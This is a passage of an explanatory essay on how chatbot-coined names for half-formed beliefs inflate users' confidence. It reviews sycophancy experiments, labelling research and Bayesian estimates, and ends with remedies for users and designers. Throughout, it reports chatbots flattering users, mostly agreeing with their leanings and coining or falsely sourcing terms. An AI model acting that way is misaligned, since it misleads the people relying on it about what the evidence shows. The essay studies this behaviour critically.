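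In these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue, and it had facts to argue with. Someone who thinks a moon landing was staged can learn something new about the evidence. But the employee's chatbot has no evidence about the office, so it could at most suggest other readings of the sighs. Arguing may not always be necessary. In the "street epistemologist" experiment, reflecting alone weakened belief about as much as talking to a questioning chatbot.

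Conlon and Schwardmann's result is more surprising, because nobody had told their chatbot to argue. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including dividing three dollars with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They made some final choices immediately and others after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

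The chatbots were sycophantic, and on average 62 per cent of the considerations they raised supported the way the person was leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the chat than without it. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the chat narrowed that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

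When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supportive share rose to 77 per cent and nearly all of the narrowing disappeared. But even this version did not push people further apart than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn useful information from the rest of the reply. This would explain why the moderating effect was weaker when the chatbot flattered more than usual, and among people who rarely used AI.

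After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best decision. At least some of that confidence was justified, because they also did slightly better, by 0.12 standard deviations, on decisions that had a correct answer. For decisions without one, there was no way to check whether the confidence was justified. But people did not become reliably surer that their first leaning was right. They became surer of their final choice, which in many cases differed from that leaning.

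How far this reassures us about the employee depends on what the chatbot knew. Most of these tasks came with all the relevant facts, and a language model can work out a tax bill but not what colleagues privately think. Participants had also only just formed their leanings, about problems set by somebody else, so they had little reason to defend them. The mix of considerations carries over better. Even a reply that is 62 per cent supportive includes other considerations, while the default chatbot in the number game mostly left people's guesses unchallenged. If the chatbot adds that people might have liked the plan but been too busy to work on it, the employee has something to weigh against the hunch.

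### Facts, tone and names

In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, some of the validating and questioning chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment from August 2026, also separated the effects of slanted information and a sycophantic tone, using ranked-choice voting, a system that many people know little about. It reports that slanted information strongly affected attitudes to the system, and that a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. In the experiments on conflicts, neither a warm, human-sounding style nor telling people that the reply came from a person had a detectable effect on how strongly they felt they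 were in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor of the three.

Wu and colleagues varied the detail and tone of short AI-written answers. They showed 304 people a series of claims, some factual and some matters of opinion. Participants marked on a slider how far they believed each claim, read an answer, and moved the slider again if they wished. The detailed answers had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while the brief ones had one source and one fact. The tone was hesitant, neutral or very confident.

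Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. A very confident tone also moved people towards the AI's position, but was less likely to make them switch sides. Across all the answers, 28.7 per cent of cases ended with people strengthening a view they shared with the AI, and 21 per cent with them switching to the AI's side. In 19.3 per cent, they moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on.

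More confidence was often appropriate here, because the answers to the factual claims were always correct and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80 per cent. The more detailed answers contained more evidence as well as more words, so the experiment can't show that length or polish is persuasive by itself.

The same difficulty is worse for names, which none of these researchers varied. The table lists what they did vary and what else could have changed with it.

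| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | The sequences the chatbot showed, or its general attitude | Its comments on the guess |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validation or challenge, with or without facts | The terms in which it put the facts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement, style and stated source | The arguments for each side |
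| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging replies, with the same instructions on tone | The arguments and the wording |
| Naveed and Fain | The chatbot's general attitude | The arguments, tone and wording |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Whether there was a chatbot, and how sycophantic it was | The information, arguments and wording |
| Wu and colleagues | Detail and confidence of tone | Length and amount of evidence |

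Some of the chatbots may well have given people names for their ideas. A sycophantic one might have told a participant who had walked out on a friend that they were "setting a boundary", which both labels and endorses the act. We couldn't tell from the results whether that phrase had more effect than a plain "you were right to leave" would have had. No published experiment seems to have had people bring their own half-formed belief to a chatbot, given them the same reply with or without a name for it, and then asked how sure they were.

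The findings on facts and validation suggest two possibilities. A name could work like validation, which is pleasant but has little influence on what people believe. This would fit the meta-analysis of brain explanations, in which irrelevant neuroscience made material more satisfying but hardly more convincing. Or the name could work like a one-sided fact. An employee who reads "Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance" learns, correctly, that specialists have studied the pattern, and may count that in favour of the hunch even though those specialists have never seen the office. If names work this way, the name should make the employee surer than "You've noticed something important" does, because the latter offers only praise.

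## When does a new word deserve the confidence it brings?

A new word deserves the confidence it brings if the person would have been less likely to come across it had their belief been false, or if it leads them to new evidence. Many words pass this test. People usually keep using a word because it helps them describe something that happens repeatedly, and people who have no word for a real experience may be less sure of it than they should be. But a chatbot can name nearly any hunch, right or wrong, so getting a name from one is weak evidence that the hunch is right. The research behind this argument concerns words that came from other people, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

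### "Personal" reasons

In 1974, Carmita Wood left her job as an administrative assistant in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University because a professor there kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits and was asked why she had quit, she could say only that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. As Clanchy recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (2023), Wood then went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group. When the women compared their experiences, it emerged that every member had gone through something similar. They decided to hold a speak-out and needed a name for the professor's behaviour to advertise it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

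The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this the main example of "hermeneutical injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. People suffer this injustice when they can't make sense of an important experience or explain it to others, partly because people like them have had too little say in how society describes such things. Another of Fricker's examples is Wendy Sanford, who had postnatal depression in the 1960s and first heard of it in a group discussion. Sanford later said that she had been blaming herself, and that in 45 minutes she learned, along with the name, about physical causes and the part that isolation played.

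It is less clear how much the name helped Wood understand her own experience. Fricker thought Wood had been unable to make sense of it even to herself. Clanchy notes that several philosophers doubt this, because Wood chose to take the problem to a feminist group. If they are right, she already knew what had happened and why it was wrong, and mainly lacked a way to explain it to an official.

The women had good reason to be more confident afterwards, but they had much of that reason before the experience had a name. Wood learned that her experience was part of a pattern when one member after another described something similar, and she would have learned this without the phrase. The phrase then made it easier for other women to recognise the pattern and describe their own cases.

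"Sexual harassment" was also a new term once, with no expert approval and no community using it, so being new doesn't discredit a term by itself. But people coined "sexual harassment" after comparing several offices, and nobody had done that when the chatbot made up "consent drift".

### Feeling strange

*Hypocognition* (Wu and Dunning, 2018) describes a broader problem that doesn't have to involve injustice. Hypocognition means lacking a mental or verbal representation of a concept. The anthropologist Robert Levy introduced the idea in 1973 after fieldwork in Tahiti, where people who had suffered a painful loss spoke of "sickness" or "feeling strange" but not of grief. Wu and Dunning suggest that people like this still feel something, but only vaguely, and don't connect it to other things they know.

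Wu and Dunning also give medical examples. About a third of people with type 2 diabetes don't know they have it. Wu and Dunning attribute this to the lack of a concept that ties the symptoms together, but many of these people may never have been tested. The evidence on expertise is better. In one study, novice doctors noticed three fewer findings per lung X-ray than experienced doctors. But the experienced doctors had also seen far more X-rays, so learning the names of the abnormalities would probably not have closed the gap.

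Wu and Dunning borrow a short story from an older experiment to show readers what it is like to lack a concept. A man shaves carefully, puts on a conservative tie, talks to his wife about buying a washing machine and makes several phone calls. His car won't start, so he walks angrily to the bus stop. They then ask readers to reread the story supposing that the man is unemployed. The tie and the phone calls now seem connected, and buying a washing machine becomes a worry.

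The example also shows how little it takes to produce that feeling. Nothing in the story establishes that the man is unemployed. If he were a bank manager with an important meeting, the tie, the calls and the anger would fit just as well. The term "pluralistic ignorance" could produce the same feeling about the sighs and the abandoned plan.

Some coined words name something real. Wu and Dunning mention "shoeburyness", a joke word for the warmth of a chair somebody has just left. Most readers will recognise the feeling, and they can trust that recognition because they have sat in such chairs. Nobody can use their own experience to check what a row of colleagues is thinking.

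### Leebish and grecious

Names may also help people learn to tell things apart. In 2007, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland showed students drawings of 16 aliens and asked them to work out which kind to approach and which to avoid. The two kinds differed slightly in the shape of the head and base. After each choice, a bell or a buzz indicated whether it was right. Some students then also saw the word "leebish" or "grecious", depending on the kind of alien. The words added no information, because the bell or buzz had already given the answer, but students who saw them learned faster. In a second experiment, spoken words also helped, but a cue about where each kind of alien lived did not.

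In an earlier conference paper, Lupyan's *Labels Facilitate Learning of Novel Categories*, students who had learned with names stayed accurate when the bell and buzz stopped, while the others got worse. Only 20 people took this part of the test, though. Many students in the group without names said they had made up their own. The few who saw names but never learned which one went with which alien did about as well as students who had seen no names, so seeing a word was not enough.

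Other researchers have had mixed results repeating this. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, ran the second experiment online and found that names did not speed up learning. Kaicher's *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (2025), which seems to be the full report of the same attempt, covers 76 people aged 22 to 78. Those who heard the names answered correctly about 8.5 percentage points more often than those who read them, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no names. The difference between hearing and reading is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's nine scores as if they came from nine people.

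Two German experiments found that names helped people sort fish. Werner reports in *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation* that the advantage remained a day later. In a later experiment, described in *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, Werner, Braun and colleagues again found that people learned better with written names, but saw only a tendency towards an advantage once the names and feedback stopped.

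In Colorado, Mertens, Colunga and Kim also found that names sped up learning, in a study of 41 students titled *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*. They then tested how well the students could tell two aliens apart. Students who had heard names noticed 80 per cent of the differences between aliens of different kinds, but only 76 per cent of equally large differences between aliens of the same kind. Without names, both figures were about 79 per cent. If names affect how adults see workplaces in the same way, the term "pluralistic ignorance" might help the employee tell a silent team from an outspoken one, but make it harder to tell a team whose members misread each other from one whose members fear the manager.

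Names probably help people learn some categories under some conditions. But in all these experiments, the researchers had already divided the aliens or the fish into two kinds. The participants only had to find the difference, so the results can't show whether a name helps people discover that there is no difference.

### Looking at the wrong feature

A name can also make a category harder to learn. In a 2011 experiment by Brojde, Porter and Colunga, names helped people learn categories based on shape but hindered them with categories based on texture or brightness. Ivanova and Hofer (2020), in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, built a mathematical model to explain both results. English words for solid objects mostly group them by shape (a spoon can be steel or wood), so English speakers who hear a name may expect shape to matter.

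In the model, a simulated learner sees 16 objects that vary in shape and material and belong to two categories. Before seeing any of them, it divides a fixed amount of expectation, k, between the two features:

k for shape + k for material = 1

The learner can add to one feature only by taking from the other. The split averages half and half without a name, and about 91 per cent to 9 with one. The learner with a name learned faster than the one without when the categories differed in the expected feature, and more slowly when they differed in the other. By the end of training, all the learners did equally well.

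Ivanova and Hofer chose these expectations themselves, so the model shows that such expectations could produce the experimental results, not that people have them. When they made the learner more willing to consider unlikely possibilities, the benefit of a helpful name almost disappeared, but a misleading name still did some harm.

The word "drift" might likewise lead the employee to compare this year's meetings with last year's and never notice that people speak freely whenever the manager is away. The simulated learner recovered from its wrong expectation because it kept receiving feedback on each object's category. The employee gets no such feedback after a meeting, so they could keep the wrong expectation for years.

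### Stretching a word, and crowding one out

Even a good word can become less informative as people use it for more things. The psychologist Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" to describe how concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and prejudice, have spread outward to new kinds of cases and downward to milder ones. For example, people extend "bullying" outward when they apply it to adults in offices as well as children in playgrounds, and downward when they apply it to a single rude remark. Haslam, Vylomova and colleagues argue in *The Cultural Dynamics of Concept Creep* (2021) that psychology has helped to develop and spread the broader concepts, though they add that few researchers had documented the trend systematically.

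Someone with a half-formed belief may learn a word in its broad sense and then draw conclusions that fit only the narrow one. If "bullying" includes a rude remark, it is easy to show that a manager is a bully, but much harder to justify what people usually infer from that, such as that the manager will do it again.

Broadening a concept can improve it. Until 1991, English law did not recognise rape within marriage, and extending the concept to husbands corrected a serious mistake. To judge a broader concept, people need to ask whether the new cases share the features that justified the conclusions about the old ones.

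People can have the right word and still fail to apply it. Philosophers after Fricker have mostly treated hermeneutical injustice as a gap in the vocabulary. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, considers this account incomplete because a distorting concept can also crowd out an accurate one. Falbo's main example is the trial of Brock Turner, a Stanford University swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller. Everybody involved had the concept of a rapist, but some of Turner's supporters pictured rapists as monsters or strangers and saw him as a "golden boy", so they would not apply the word to him even after his conviction.

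Chatbots pose this risk because they can nearly always supply a word. Suppose Wood had consulted one trained only on texts written before 1975. It could have coined a good term, but it would more likely have offered an existing one, such as "flirting" or "office humour". Either term, confidently defined, might have made her less sure that the professor had done anything wrong.

The term "sexual harassment" itself may not quite fit the experiences it names. Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that such terms help by presenting an experience as a new instance of a wrong people already recognise, but that this also distorts how people understand the experience. A word can therefore justify a good deal of confidence that something is wrong, but less confidence about exactly what.

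### How much evidence is a word?

We can estimate how far a word should change a belief by asking how often people would come across such a word if the belief were true, and how often if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the employee thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the pattern they sense is real, meaning that it occurs in enough workplaces to be worth naming. Suppose also that established terms exist for 60 per cent of real patterns and 15 per cent of unreal ones. Out of 1,000 hunches like the employee's, 300 would be about real patterns, and 180 of those would have an established term. The other 700 would be about unreal patterns, and 105 of those would have one too. So if the employee discovers an established term, the chance that the pattern is real rises to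 180 out of 285, or about 63 per cent.

Suppose a chatbot supplies a term for 98 per cent of real patterns and 95 per cent of unreal ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. It would name 294 of the real patterns and 665 of the unreal ones, so the chance that a named pattern is real is only 294 ÷ 959, or 0.31. An employee who treats the chatbot's term like an established one will put that chance at 0.63.

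All of these inputs are invented. Nobody has measured how often chatbots name patterns that don't exist, so the 95 per cent could be wrong. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a chatbot supplies a term about as often when the pattern doesn't exist as when it does, getting a term is almost no evidence that the pattern exists, however well the term fits.

The employee can do better by checking whether anyone else uses the term. The table adds two possible results of this check, again with invented figures and a starting belief of 0.30.

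| What the employee finds out | Frequency if the pattern is real | Frequency if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot supplied a term | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| An established term exists | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.63 |
| A source documents the pattern in several workplaces | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.81 |
| A search finds no established term | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 0.17 |

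"Pluralistic ignorance" would pass the check, because the employee could find studies that describe the pattern and how researchers detected it. The term would then justify much more confidence, even though it came from a chatbot, because those studies would probably not exist if the pattern weren't real. "Consent drift" would fail the check, and the employee should then be less sure than before they asked.

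An established term deserves some trust because many people have usually used it. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, describe a language as a store of abstractions that people have developed together over generations. This makes it partly reasonable to trust words in common use, a habit Hemmatian and Sloman observed. But people can keep a word for a long time even when it refers to nothing. Wu and Dunning recount that around 1840, doctors in Vienna blamed cholera on "miasmas", foul-smelling poisonous vapours. The theory was wrong, but it led people to keep things clean, which did help and probably made the word seem more credible than it was. In a field that rarely tests its ideas, far more than 15 per cent of unreal patterns may have established terms.

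Wood's case is a reason to be careful with the last row of the table. A search in 1974 would have found no established term for what the professor did, and by the table's figures, that should have lowered her belief in a pattern from 0.30 to 0.17. But those figures assume that most real patterns get a name. If the people who experience a pattern have little influence on the vocabulary, perhaps only 10 per cent of such patterns have a term, compared with 5 per cent of unreal ones. Finding no term should then lower the belief only to 0.29. So the absence of a word is much weaker evidence against a pattern when the people who needed the word had little chance to establish one.

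### From the pattern to the office

Even a belief that deserves 0.81 is only about whether the pattern exists. Whether this office is an instance of it is a separate question, and the answer needs evidence from the office:

chance that this office has the pattern = chance that the pattern is real × chance that this office has it if it is real

Wood knew her own case firsthand but not how many other women had one like it, and she learned that from the group's stories. The employee, by contrast, can easily learn that pluralistic ignorance exists, since psychologists have documented it, but doesn't know what the colleagues think. Reading more studies would hardly help, and neither would asking the chatbot for typical signs, because it would base its examples on the employee's own guess, as in Batista and Griffiths's model.

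People can be right about a pattern and still misjudge instances of it. Falbo gives the mild example of someone who knows what fruit is but doesn't realise that an avocado is one. Wu and Dunning use the term hypercognition for the opposite mistake, applying a familiar concept where it doesn't belong. Heart specialists, for example, were more likely than infectious disease specialists to diagnose a case as heart disease, and doctors without a specialty made the best diagnoses. Heart disease is a real condition that the specialists knew well, but it could still be the wrong diagnosis for the patient.

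Someone who has just learned a term may be prone to this too. Wu and Dunning mention a Twitter user who had learned about the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people fail to notice how unskilled they are, and now saw it "everywhere". They add that nobody had formally tested whether learning a concept makes people see too much of it. If it does, the employee may count several new examples of pluralistic ignorance in the following week, and it will be hard to tell whether they are noticing real cases they used to miss or applying the term too loosely.

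Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in five teams with quiet meetings has pluralistic ignorance, and that sighs and abandoned plans turn up in 60 per cent of those teams and 40 per cent of the other quiet ones. The employee's observations should then raise the chance that this office has it from 20 to 27 per cent. For "consent drift", the employee would also have to allow for the doubt about whether the pattern exists at all. If the chance that it exists is 0.31 and the other figures are the same, the chance for this office is 0.31 × 0.27, or about 8 per cent. Someone who wrongly used 0.63 instead of 0.31 would get 17 per cent.

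But pluralistic ignorance requires colleagues to be wrong about one another, so better evidence would show them misjudging each other's views. Suppose three colleagues separately tell the employee, "I have my doubts, but everyone else seems happy with it." If that happens in 30 per cent of teams with pluralistic ignorance and 3 per cent of other teams, the chance that this team has it rises from 27 to 79 per cent.

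## What can users and designers do to keep the word without the false confidence?

Users can restate the belief without the new word, find out who else uses it, name a case it would not cover, and ask for other descriptions of the same facts. Designers can build chatbots that tell users when they have made up a term, offer more than one term, and ask a question before naming anything. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on number puzzles, performance ratings and conspiracy theories, but apparently not on the names chatbots give to people's hunches. If the employee's hunch is right, a good remedy should leave them about as sure as before, or surer.

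### Saying it without the word

In a 2008 blog post, *Taboo Your Words*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described one remedy, which is to stop using a disputed word and say what you mean by it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one claims that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and the other claims that nobody has an auditory experience. These claims can both be true, so the two people no longer disagree.

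Dropping a word can also reveal a disagreement. Suppose the employee and a colleague both think the team has "consent drift". Without the phrase, the employee might say, "Most of us doubt these plans when we approve them." The colleague might say, "We like the plans, but they change bit by bit until nobody recognises them." Only the employee thinks people are hiding doubts.

Yudkowsky recommends describing "outward observables and interior mechanisms", meaning what you would see and what makes it happen, rather than just defining the word or replacing it with another. "A gradual slide into unwanted plans" is therefore little better than "consent drift". The employee could instead say, "Everybody approved the plan, I heard some sighs and a remark by the coffee machine, and nobody has worked on it since. I think each person had doubts but assumed the others were keen." The first sentence contains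 all the employee's evidence and the second is a guess, a distinction that is hard to see when one phrase covers both.

Yudkowsky argues for the technique but doesn't test it. The nearest evidence is Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, where having people write their own explanations cut the advantage of jargon by about half, though they could still use the jargon if they wanted. The employee also doesn't have to give up "pluralistic ignorance" for good, since it is still the best phrase to type into a search engine.

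### Asking who uses it

A term can give the impression that other people already know about the pattern it names. To test that impression, the employee could ask the AI, "Did you make this term up? If not, who uses it, and where?" They should then check the answer elsewhere. Although the language model that produced "actorive" identified it as not really a word, Google's AI suggested a false history for it.

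People found circular explanations less satisfying when they learned that a label was not in common use, so asking where a term came from will probably help. It may not remove the effect entirely, because a name could suggest a hidden cause even when users know it was made up. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking makes chatbot users less confident.

### A meeting that would not count

If the employee counts both complaints and praise for the plan as signs of consent drift, no meeting could show that they are wrong. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what would not count as consent drift. For example, they might rule it out if people sigh and nod but then work hard on the plan without being asked.

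Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, tested something similar with Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle. The rule was any three ascending numbers. Participants proposed their own sequences, as in Wason's original, and had three chances to state the rule. Before starting, half of the 120 participants learned to list the features of an example and test the opposite of each. Someone who noticed that 2-4-6 goes up would try a sequence that goes down.

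| | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a descending sequence | 95% | 60% |
| Found the rule | 47 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Found it on the first guess | 27 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The improvement is large, but the puzzle suited the training because "ascending" has an obvious opposite, unlike "consent drift". The untrained group also did unusually badly on the first guess, which about 20 per cent of people normally get right. The training combined listing features, testing them one at a time and thinking of opposites, so the experiment can't show which part helped. People who found the rule after training also took longer to find it.

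Branchini and colleagues also describe an older version of the puzzle in which names seem to have helped. Experimenters called ascending sequences "DAX" and all others "MED", and asked people to find both rules. About 60 per cent found the DAX rule on their first guess. One likely reason is that people paid more attention to sequences that didn't fit DAX when those sequences had their own name and weren't just wrong answers. The most useful example of MED was 6-4-2, which differs from 2-4-6 only in its order. For the same reason, the employee would learn more by comparing two quiet meetings, one followed by work on the plan and one not, than by comparing a quiet meeting with a shouting match.

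### Considering the opposite

People can also ask what they would think if the facts had pointed the other way. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this approach in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

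The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a form of this that the employee could easily use. People judging a scientific study asked themselves whether they would have rated it as highly if it had reached the opposite conclusion, which reduced their bias. The employee could ask, "Would I have taken the sighs for doubt if everybody had then worked hard on the plan?" If not, the sighs are weaker evidence than they seemed.

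Later tests have had mixed results. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen, by surveying 1,221 British public managers and employees about tasks such as rating a worker's performance. Asking for two reasons why the starting number was inappropriate reduced the bias, though an exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depended on the context. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, the technique lowered ratings of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 after a high starting number. That difference was only just significant, and ratings of the supplier's service did not reliably differ.

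Considering the opposite had more discouraging results in a preregistered comparison with a control group. It did little to stop people from choosing information they agreed with, and did not significantly reduce their tendency to judge evidence by whether it suited their views. Those habits are closer to the employee's problem than anchoring is.

People with weak or neutral opinions may do better to consider alternatives, since a vague hunch has no clear opposite. In an experiment described in the same review, people read data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Those who then had to explain two possible relationships, such as a negative link and no link at all, judged the data more accurately than those who explained only one. A follow-up suggested that this works only if people find the alternative believable. So the employee should ask a chatbot for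 rival descriptions that a sensible colleague might actually give, along with a way to tell them apart:

| Possible description | What it claims | How the employee could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Each person doubts the plan but thinks the others like it | Ask people separately what they think, and what they think the others think |
| Groupthink | People value agreement so much that they stop looking for problems | Ask people privately to name a weakness in the plan |
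| Fear of the manager | People have doubts but don't dare to voice them | Compare anonymous comments with signed ones |
| Too much work | People like the plan but have no time for it | Ask what they did instead |

### Turning a claim into a question

The way the employee phrases the hunch can affect the reply even before the model gives it a name. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, varied the wording of messages to language models. Models gave more sycophantic replies to statements than to questions, and sycophancy increased when users sounded more certain or presented the view as their own. *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, in Science in Parliament, reports that the researchers tested 440 variations on models including GPT-5, and that rephrasing statements as questions reduced "agreement bias" by 24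 per cent.

Asking an AI "Do my colleagues doubt the plans they approve, and how could I tell?" should get a more balanced answer than stating "My colleagues approve plans they secretly doubt." But asking "Why do my colleagues hide their doubts?" assumes that they have doubts, just as Kevin Roose's questions assumed that Bing's trainers had last names.

Chatbots could also do the rephrasing themselves. In the same research, having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This might be particularly useful once the employee has a name for the problem. "We have a consent drift problem" sounds surer than "something is off in those meetings", so a chatbot may be more likely to agree with it. However, Dubois and colleagues measured the models' replies, not what people came to believe.

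### Asking before naming

A chatbot that asks "Has anyone told you that they dislike the plan?" lets the employee examine the hunch before it has a name. The closest test of this approach is the experiment in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Marco Meyer and colleagues, 2024). Street epistemologists ask people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief.

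The researchers had 2,036 Americans rate seven conspiracy theories. They then randomly assigned three quarters of the participants to reflect on a conspiracy theory and the rest to reflect on a statement about food. They kept only people who agreed with at least one idea of the kind assigned to them.

In an early result, the chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs, but not reliably more than writing down reasons or reservations did on its own. The drop looked largest among people who wrote down their reservations, though that could be chance.

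Still, the method suits the employee because the chatbot didn't need to supply any facts. It may also work better early on. People who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate did not change significantly, and the researchers suspect that their answers reflected how sure they already were. If so, the employee may be less willing to reconsider when the chatbot names the hunch before asking questions.

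*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts leading questions as a form of sycophancy because they can signal agreement without stating it. An example would be "How long have your colleagues been hiding their doubts?" Asking more questions may not help much. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the number of questions the chatbot asked was unrelated to how far people with opposite leanings converged. They converged more when it gave more opposing arguments and more objective facts.

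### Labelling the label

When a chatbot supplies a term, it can state the term's origin in the same reply: "I don't know of an established term for this, so I'll call it 'consent drift', which is a phrase I just made up." Chatbots may not always recognise when they have coined something, so designers could add a separate step that looks up each unfamiliar term and marks those that nobody else seems to use. To make their neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model draft each reply and then used a similar second step to remove any validating language. They did not test a check for coined terms.

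If an AI offered several terms and explained how they differ, as in the table of rival descriptions, it would be harder to mistake one apt phrase for a diagnosis. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes research on "provocations", short critiques or alternatives shown alongside an AI's output. These made people examine the output more closely when drawing up shortlists and doing other knowledge work. The employee might still pick the term they like best, so they need ways to check the terms more than they need a longer list.

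The examples a chatbot gives matter too. In the number game, random examples helped far more people find the rule than the default chatbot's examples did. A chatbot has no random sample of offices to draw on, but it could describe quiet teams that researchers have studied, including some whose members turned out to agree.

A chatbot could go further and argue against the hunch. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people who play devil's advocate often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and an AI may do this better. The paper cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under the right conditions. Those predictions had verifiable answers, but here neither the employee nor the chatbot knows what the colleagues think.

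### What people will put up with

Many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. Asked to continue with one, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. The researchers conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough.

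Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. People rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies. So people may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, which would give companies little commercial reason to increase it and perhaps little reason to reduce it.

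A chatbot that agrees less can make users' beliefs more accurate. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices solve problems, and the less sycophantic one moved more wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a chatbot can also become too resistant to new information. If a user adds that three colleagues have each admitted to having doubts, the chatbot should take the user's hunch more seriously, but one that treats every new message as pressure might not.

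Constant questioning could also stop a good idea from becoming clear. Since reflection weakened ordinary beliefs too in Meyer's experiment, it may weaken hunches that are right. If Carmita Wood had consulted a chatbot that challenged every sentence, she might have given up before she met other women with the same experience. A better chatbot would first help someone like her describe what happened, in as much detail as she wanted, and only then ask what else could explain it. It could also suggest comparing experiences with other people, as Wood's group did before anyone proposed a name.
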